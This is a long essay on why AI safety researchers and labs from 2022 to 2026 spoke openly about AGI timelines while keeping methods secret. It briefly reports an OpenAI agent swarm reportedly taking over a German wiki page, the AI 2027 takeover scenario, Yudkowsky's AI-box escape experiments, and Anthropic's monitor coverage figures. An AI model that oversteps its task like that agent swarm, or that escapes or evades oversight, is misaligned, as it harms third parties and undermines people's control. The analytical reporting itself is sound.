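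Both models also fix each developer's capability at the start, so they can represent a published test score but not a recipe like Chinchilla's that makes the reader more capable. Armstrong's model can, however, show what happens if publicity brings in new competitors. With *e* = 1, μ = 2 and all capabilities public, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. That is about three times the increase when two existing rivals learn each other's capabilities, so in this model a disclosure that persuades new companies to enter does more harm than one that only informs existing ones.

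## Why safety researchers began to speak openly about short timelines, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, several prominent safety researchers who had been careful about what they said in public began saying openly that AGI was probably near and might kill everyone. Most explained why. Some no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. Others thought there was no secret left to keep, saw that the public had begun to listen after ChatGPT, or had left an AI company and wanted to speak freely.

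### Yudkowsky gives up on avoiding panic

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted a LessWrong essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to make AGI safe in time, and that people should work to improve its chances slightly instead of setting their hearts on success. He measured "dignity" in log odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds counting as one unit, so raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts as much as raising it from 33 to 50 per cent. The date left some readers unsure whether he meant it. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and a final answer, in which he half-pretended that the essay was an April Fool's prank, were jokes.

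Yudkowsky wrote the essay as questions and answers. One imaginary questioner asked whether it was unwise to speak so plainly when fools might do something desperate. He replied that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that this had worked no better than his other efforts, and that there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He also thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked about the danger, even if some who overheard them panicked.

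This reason for speaking openly depends on having no plan that publicity could disrupt. MIRI had one until December 2020, when Soares reported that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed. A public scare might have interfered with that research while it looked promising, but by 2022 silence protected very little. His change of mind came eight months before ChatGPT's release, so public interest in ChatGPT can't explain it. His answer dealt only with panic and did not discuss whether frightening people about AGI might persuade some of them to build it.

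The replies were divided. One reader said the essay and a technical report had made them realise that the experts had no solution, and had convinced them to work on the problem. Another valued the honesty but expected the essay to demoralise many people and psychologically harm some. A third said their brother refused to worry about AI partly because Yudkowsky had run experiments in which he played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement, then kept the conversations private. The brother thought this looked like the behaviour of a cult. This is only one family's story, but it suggests that secrecy about the evidence can make the warning less believable.

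Another commenter had read a private draft in which Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting doom, and didn't know whether he would ever release it. Two months later Yudkowsky published such a list, *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that he had failed several times to organise the material well and was publishing it poorly organised because "the alternative was publishing nothing". He was also dismayed that nobody else had written such a list in the roughly five years he had been too busy with other things.

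He also argued that restraint by a few groups would not be enough, because the chips needed for AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. If the leading developers all held back, they would only gain time. He still thought that publishing algorithms was harmful, but he no longer expected a few careful people to prevent the harm by keeping quiet.

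In *AGI Ruin* he also wrote that a world likely to survive would have a written plan, and that "the plan is not secret". Four years earlier, MIRI had decided to keep its most promising research to itself. But he still held some things back in the essay. He argued that the first developers of a safe AGI would have to use it for some drastic act that stopped anyone else from building an unsafe one, such as destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Every real candidate he knew of was too extreme to discuss in public, so he chose an example he could deny wanting to carry out.

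### The taboo on asking for delay

Safety researchers had long agreed that they shouldn't speed AI up, but few proposed trying to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published that December, Grace (2022) wrote that the subject had been under "a quasi-taboo". She had spent months asking people why, and she answered their reasons one by one.

Some feared losing the goodwill of AI companies. Byrnes, the safety researcher who later disputed Millidge's case against secrecy, predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites. Others thought such a campaign would betray friends who worked on AI. Grace replied that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either. In a survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. She thought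 the companies might well punish critics, but that this didn't make criticism a betrayal. She added that people outside the safety community could ask for delay even if its members felt they couldn't.

Others thought that slowing down would let a more reckless rival win. Grace answered this with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build a dangerous AI. Building uses up 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if either player builds, there is some chance that everything is destroyed and both lose 10. She set that chance at 50 per cent, and the table also applies her payoffs to a lower and a higher chance.

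| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Rival holds back: result of building / holding back | Rival builds: result of building / holding back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +3 / 0 | −4 / −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1 / 0 | −6 / −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10 / 0 | −10.5 / −10 | Hold back |

With these payoffs, a player should always build when the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent and never build when it is above 90 per cent. In between, if both players are holding back, neither has a reason to change. So persuading both that the risk is 50 per cent instead of 30 could end the race, which is a strong argument for talking about the danger. But the same warning may make the prize look larger. At 50 per cent risk, a player whose rival is holding back should build if the prize is worth more than 12 units, not the 10 assumed here. Grace presented the game only to show that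 people had been too quick to assume an arms race.

She also disputed the belief that only a small intellectual elite could understand the argument. She had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist had ranted to her about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had agreed with her and shown her a book he was reading on the subject. She suspected that the firmest sceptics were intellectuals close to the AI safety community, who had more reputation at stake. She admitted that these anecdotes were weak evidence, but safety researchers could test her view by speaking to the public.

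Grace's suggestions included warning the world through television appearances, opinion articles and science fiction, but also having laboratories publish less research that helps their competitors. Drawing on her earlier study of Szilard, she proposed a journal that would verify a result and announce that it existed without printing the details. A rival could still learn from such an announcement that something was worth looking for.

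She published the essay three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, but the conversations behind it had begun long before. Some readers accepted her reasoning but still opposed a slowdown because they feared it would create the kind of overhang Jones had described. A later reviewer called the essay one of the most important of 2022, but worried that people could no longer discuss the costs of slowing AI calmly once the argument had become a public campaign.

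### After ChatGPT

The forum essay *Just Pivot to AI* stated most plainly that the information was already public. Its author had believed it was extremely risky and very unethical to do anything that might convince more people of the scaling hypothesis. The evidence had been public for years, but the author thought most people hadn't believed it until ChatGPT alarmed Meta and other companies. In the author's view, an arms race had now started, and the companies would soon convince the remaining doubters, including hostile governments.

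The author had previously told people not to work on AI at all, but now concluded that there was no longer much reason to avoid AI projects outside the top laboratories. This doesn't follow from the secret being out. Repeating a fact adds little harm when everyone who matters already believes it, but a new product or training method can still do harm. The author accepted this in warning against capabilities work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

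Others drew a more political lesson from the same events. In February 2023 Yudkowsky explained his views on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. The hosts introduced the episode by saying that, according to their guest, superintelligence would almost certainly end humanity, and one told the other he hadn't expected the conversation to hit him so hard. Yudkowsky had gone on the show to talk to people who knew little about AI, and they took him seriously.

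The next month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wrote that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, citing OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a study of it by Microsoft researchers. They could argue for caution using what the companies had published, without needing anything safety researchers had kept secret.

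Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME magazine he called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. The article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

In May the Center for AI Safety followed with a shorter statement, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, together with hundreds of scientists and public figures. The organisers explained that people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many others shared them. This is a remedy for Bostrom's signalling hazard. Neither letter included a forecast of when AGI would arrive, but both made it easier for respectable people to give one.

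### MIRI puts the public first

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organization's leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would learn to control advanced AI in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop its development for a very long time. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) defined its aim as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide.

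Bourgon's announcement separates the reasons more clearly than most. MIRI's researchers already expected AGI soon, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected and made it seem more likely that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. The public and policymakers had also reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. Bourgon cited the reception of Yudkowsky's interview and article, the May statement, and public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks. He had also attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Bourgon still thought MIRI's policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he considered every other plan even less likely to work.

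The first of these developments also weakened the case for MIRI's older secrecy. Soares had written in 2018 that hiding theoretical insights matters less if existing methods are already close to producing AGI. By 2024 MIRI's staff believed more firmly that existing methods were that close, and the research that the secrecy protected had failed. Bourgon now described honest, candid communication as generally a good default. The 2018 rule had covered research results, whereas the new strategy was mostly about telling people what MIRI believed, so it didn't commit MIRI to publishing technical ideas that could speed up AI.

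MIRI became more open about forecasts. By Taylor's account, someone around the institute had discouraged her in 2017 from even blogging about timelines. In 2024 Bourgon published a poll of most of MIRI's researchers. The median forecast was that AGI was 9 years away, and one forecast of 52 years raised the mean to 14.6.

One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement of the new priorities, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best, and that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and laboratory leaders would achieve more over the next few years than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. An outside commenter feared that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical work.

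Another asked why an institute that needed to persuade officials published its main arguments on LessWrong instead of in journals or the press. Someone replied that journals are far slower and that posts on the forums and Twitter reach decision-makers surprisingly often. If that is true, it is a good reason for MIRI to post there, but it also undermines the idea that people can discuss timelines on a forum without outsiders noticing.

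In a later discussion, one person described the difference as a matter of tone, saying that MIRI had been more willing to play along with AI companies before 2022 and more willing to criticise them openly afterwards. A critic answered that MIRI also needed to investigate why playing along had once seemed a plausible strategy. Yudkowsky's remark that his restraint hadn't worked leaves open whether it was a mistake or just failed.

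### People who left the laboratories

Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his remarks affected the company. He had said for years that AGI was far off, but had shortened his forecast from 30–50 years or more to 5–20 years, though without much confidence. The shorter forecast made his message more urgent, and leaving Google let him speak freely.

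Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Grace had thanked for discussing her essay, later worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the document in question was harmless and that he had angered the company by warning its board about poor security. OpenAI denied firing him for the warnings. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages, in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible.

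He based the forecast mainly on trends. Each year, compute for the largest models was growing about threefold, and better algorithms were making each unit of compute about three times as effective. He also expected large gains from turning chatbots into agents that could work independently. He predicted that by 2027 these trends would bring an advance comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and at the AI labs, understood what was coming, and he wanted the rest of the world to know. He said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge in the field and San Francisco gossip. If so, the leading labs learned little from him, though investors and officials may have learned a lot. He was also starting an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

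In the same essays, Aschenbrenner urged the laboratories to lock down their algorithms, accusing them of leaving their most important secrets open to Chinese spies. By his figures, algorithms improve threefold each year, so a rival who stole two years of improvements would gain as much as if it had acquired about ten times as many chips. He wanted the forecast to be widely known but the methods kept to very few people. Szilard had made much the same choice in 1939, and both men wanted their own side to win the race. Yudkowsky and MIRI wanted nobody to build AGI, so they had more reason to fear that an alarming forecast would speed up the race.

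Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as AGI approached. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not enforce such agreements. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. One co-author was the blogger Scott Alexander. Grace had responded in her essay to his list of reasons for doubting that people should try to slow AI down.

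In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were predicting AGI within five years, but that hardly anyone had described a plausible path through its development. Because they found claims about the future often frustratingly vague, they made theirs concrete enough for others to dispute, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Before publishing, they ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, which was more review than most forum posts about timelines received. Several members of the team thought AGI would probably take somewhat longer than in the scenario, though they treated 2027 as the single most likely year.

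The first reason safety researchers gave for speaking openly was that it would do little additional harm. Company heads were already announcing short timelines, so an outside forecast added little to what investors had heard. AI 2027 did add new detail. In its scenario, the leading company uses its own AI to speed up its research while the public falls months behind on what the systems can do, and in one ending the AI kills everyone. Officials could learn from it which developments to watch for, while companies had less to learn because they were already trying to automate research themselves.

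### The book, and what people still kept quiet

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares, who had announced MIRI's secrecy in 2018, was now promoting a book for the general public. While fundraising afterwards, MIRI (2025) described the book and its publicity as something it had never tried before.

MIRI had already released *The Problem*, a free introduction to the same danger. *The Problem* opens with the leading companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a person can do, and says that recent progress seems to have brought that goal "within reach". In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares thought it was fairly easy to predict that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but hard to predict when someone would build one.

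They also argued that publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques should be illegal. Although they had begun to address the public, they still wanted such techniques kept secret. They no longer believed that a few volunteers could keep them secret and wanted governments to enforce secrecy on everyone.

Others continued to practise restraint. Conjecture left its secrecy rules on its website while its leader, Leahy, campaigned publicly against the race to AGI. Leake was still asking people to stop publishing in 2024. Grace, MIRI and Aschenbrenner all favoured speaking about the danger but keeping at least some of the techniques secret.

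Employees of the leading companies probably knew the most about how near AGI was, but many of them could say little about it. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking AI companies to let staff publicly raise concerns about risk, as long as they protected trade secrets. Kokotajlo signed by name, while the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

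## Companies that announce AGI and conceal their methods, 2025 to 2026

While employees of the leading AI companies were asking for more freedom to talk about risk, the companies were openly discussing how near AGI was. In 2020 a LessWrong reader had worried that a comment explaining why rivals should copy OpenAI would get too much attention. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive was making a similar case to potential investors. The companies kept their training methods secret and withheld their best models for months at a time.

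### The companies' own forecasts

On 9 February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI. He first observed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He wrote that a developer could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains. In 2020 Jones had used public figures to try to work out whether a far larger model would be worth its price. Investors could now read the answer from Altman, who had seen the private figures.

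Altman also said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. His example, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted that day, was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At a tenfold yearly rate, the price would have fallen only about 20-fold over that time.

That autumn Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that OpenAI would have systems doing AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information.

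In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the scaling laws had more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that if they held for only another year or two, they would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Three years earlier, his company had put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

The same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave figures from inside the company. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director in 2018, wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. They wrote that it had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. They thanked Andy Jones for his feedback. A LessWrong curator had once hesitated to promote Jones's post about an overhang.

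In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by its own measurements, the company had built its research intern on time. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said it was "making strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

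Eleven days later Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no person involved. At the second-highest level AI "leads", which Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains as completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at the top level.

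Google's leaders have also begun to talk this way. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

### What the figures measure

The companies chose what to count in all of these figures, and they did the counting.

| Figure | How the company got it | Its main weakness |
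|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Records of lines merged | Lines measure quantity, and people still choose the goals |
| Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Records of lines merged | Anthropic calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity |
| Research staff produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview | The median answer in a poll of 130 employees | People judge their own speed badly |
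| OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays for each human workday | Agents' total running time | Running time doesn't show whether the work was useful |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work | Ratings based on Slack messages and other work records | Anthropic designed the index and applied it to itself |

Anthropic and OpenAI stated several of these weaknesses themselves. OpenAI also reported that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

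METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, had already objected to evidence from staff surveys when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

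The results of one Anthropic test depended heavily on which cases the company picked. Favaro and Clark's colleagues found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The judge preferred the best model's idea 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the person's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20 per cent of the time. The first result is good evidence that models are improving. Neither result shows how often Claude's judgment is better overall, because Anthropic sorted the moments by how well the person had done.

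Anthropic also had money at stake. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it published Favaro and Clark's warning, which called for the option of an industry-wide pause. A warning that a product may soon improve itself also implies that the product is very good. Tom's Hardware wondered how much of the warning was bluster, since Anthropic had described its Mythos model as too powerful to release a few weeks earlier.

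### What Anthropic let METR see

The best check on these claims came in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

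The estimate is rough, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the result falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, so without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

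Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. According to Infobae, METR conceded that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

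Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the two lead writers of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, defended the cuts. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially costly and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His 2020 paper had publicly explained how to divide compute between a larger model and more text.

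The arrangement resembles the go-between that a commenter had suggested to Taylor in 2019, and it partly worked. Outsiders got a number from people who don't work for Anthropic and learned roughly how uncertain it was, but they still couldn't settle the next dispute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some sceptics blamed the cuts for a lack of rigour, and that others attributed Anthropic's progress to spending on compute that was growing even faster. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but that is only part of all spending on compute, and readers can't tell whether the finding answers the objection without seeing the evidence.

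The cuts may also have hidden the less valuable part of the secret. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Executives at a rival company who shared those expectations now know that a company has probably done much better, and that extra training compute was not the reason. If Wiener was right that knowing a problem can be solved is about half the work, Anthropic allowed METR to publish that half. The damage was probably small because OpenAI was already running thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day for its heaviest users, but a company further behind may have learned something.

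### Models that stay inside

Companies used to withhold models mainly to keep them from spammers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In 2026 a company may be using a model it hasn't released to help build the next one. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up at Anthropic came from unreleased models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

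Outsiders who judge progress by the models they can buy will therefore underestimate it. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index and attributed the difference to its inclusion of newer models. Thezvi thought the internal models ruled out the view that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though someone looking only at public models could still argue for it.

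Anthropic's published wording could also mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it would have reassured a legislator more than the private version justified.

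Anthropic was franker with investors. On 2 November 2026 it amended the filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report that relays TechCrunch, Anthropic warned that it had failed to spot significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might fail again. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Anthropic wrote that no current model had crossed this threshold but that it might soon reach it. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so they have a reason to be careful in such a filing, though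 they also have a reason to list every risk they can think of.

### The case for telling the public more

Kokotajlo had argued against this kind of arrangement in a 2025 forum post, saying that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He had once believed that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but had come to think they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He pointed out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

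He wanted companies to release their most relevant internal measurements and let employees describe how the company was using its models. He also wanted them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use, so that the researchers could look for faults and study how to make the models safe.

One commenter thought these measures would greatly speed up other developers by pointing them towards the right research, helping them raise very large investments, and letting them train their own models on the best models' answers. The commenter also doubted that American companies spied on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project, so openness might give domestic rivals information they would not otherwise get.

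Another commenter accepted that a company had good reasons not to do this alone, but thought a government requirement that applied to everyone would be different. The questions would then be whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind, and whether that mattered more than the benefits of an informed public. The commenter suspected that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was going on. Everyone else could dismiss it as hype, because no credible source had confirmed it.

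The first commenter replied with some less obvious effects. Sharing might slow the field down by making algorithmic secrets less worth paying for, though the commenter didn't know how far to trust such reasoning. Companies that guard their secrets well may also be the ones that take safety seriously, in which case a transparency rule would hurt the most careful companies most. The commenter also saw perhaps a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would lead companies to spend less on safety.

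The three measures carry different risks. Access to a model's answers is the riskiest, as the distillation of o1 showed, though limiting how much each researcher could use would slow copying. Employees' accounts of their work might reveal which research directions had worked. Measurements of overall progress reveal the least about methods, and since 2025 companies have started to publish some of them without being asked. These measurements also help the people Kokotajlo most wanted to inform, because a legislator can use a figure for the pace of progress without understanding what caused it.

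OpenAI has come to support some disclosure. In a December 2025 post, it called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In September 2026 it wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It said it would keep publishing without such a rule, while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". Anthropic likewise urged its competitors to publish measurements like its own, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*.

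Requiring all companies to publish their methods would solve a problem that Szilard faced in 1939. A company that publishes alone informs its rivals and learns nothing in return. Under a common rule, each company would also learn from the others, though the leader would still give away more than it got.

Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose what to disclose and when. Fortune (2026) reported that in the days before OpenAI published its research figures, evidence emerged that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. A rule that required disclosure of progress figures but not incidents would not have required OpenAI to report it.

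Some of what OpenAI did publish suggests what a good rule might require. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop, so total use fell by only about 2 per cent. An official designing a slowdown could learn from these figures that limiting one model will mostly move the work to others, while a rival would learn nothing about how to train a better model.

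Anthropic's figures on oversight are similar. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions Anthropic analysed in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious. Regulators might well ask about the rest, and nobody could use these figures to build a stronger model.

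Better data may not end the disagreement about where AI is heading. CSET observed that experts hold different assumptions about how AI research works, and that new measurements of automation may not be enough to decide between them. If the share of research that Claude leads jumps, someone who thinks research is mostly labour will see the start of an intelligence explosion, while someone who thinks it depends mostly on compute or rare good ideas will expect a bottleneck.

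### Whether forecasts bring about what they predict

People who publish short timelines are accused of making self-fulfilling forecasts. If AI 2027 convinces a company that its competitors will have superhuman programmers within two years, the company may speed up and help make the forecast come true. Kokotajlo in effect answers this with his belief that rivals would race as hard as they could regardless. That answer would be weak for 2015, when a handful of founders were deciding whether to start, but it is better for 2025.

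Much of what AI 2027 described had started before its publication in April 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Code, its programming agent, that February, and Altman had published his observations the same month. A commenter on Interconnects, who found the scenario aggressive but plausible, summarised its core argument as being that companies might fully automate research engineering within a few years, and that even without AI's help, people would then need perhaps five more years to build an AI that could do all AI research.

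OpenAI set its dates for an automated researcher about six months after AI 2027 appeared, so the scenario could have influenced those dates. But The Information described an automated researcher as something companies like OpenAI had long wanted, and the order of events can't show where the particular dates came from. OpenAI's target was also self-fulfilling in a much more direct way, because the company decided what counted as an intern, assigned the people and chips, and judged the result.

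METR's charts of how long a task AI can complete are more clearly connected to what companies say. Favaro and Clark cited them first in their evidence, writing that this length was now doubling about every four months, down from seven, and that if the trend held, AI could be doing tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Safety researchers designed the measurement to track danger, and it became part of Anthropic's public account of its own progress months before the company planned to sell shares. This shows that Anthropic found the charts persuasive or expected readers to, but not that the charts changed what it planned to build or what investors paid.

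Thezvi thought that METR's findings put progress several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. Progress could be ahead whether the forecasters foresaw the acceleration or helped cause it. The main cause METR identified was Anthropic's use of its own models, which suggests that they foresaw it, since an outside essay can't give a company better models. Forecasts could still have attracted some of the money that paid for those models. Evidence of that would have to come from investors' memos or companies' internal plans, which may never become public. The emails about OpenAI's founding did only because Musk sued.

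### Announcing progress in order to slow it

On 12 September 2026, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that AI was progressing so fast that companies needed to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Brinsa writes that Amodei's first concern was AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. For years, people had kept quiet about fast progress because they feared that discussing it would encourage a race. Amodei was announcing it in the hope of persuading other companies and their governments to hold back.

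OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, according to The Indian Express. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Five days after the essay, Anthropic published its 26 per cent figure, writing that the public needed more information while the world considered slowing down.

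Favaro and Clark had explained in June why Anthropic wouldn't pause on its own. A pause by one company would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation they wanted. A joint pause would require several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. That is hard to verify because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause with the others if such checks existed. Secrecy about training therefore hinders a slowdown as well as rivals, because nobody can verify that a company has paused if it doesn't let outsiders inspect its training.

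*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed laws, which Common Dreams lists in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and a government could block a model that failed independent tests. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic finished training one of its internal models in July, so under such a rule it could not have used that model to build the next ones until September or October, by which time it had finished training at least one more.

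He added that Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He still called halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get there first and the benefits were great.

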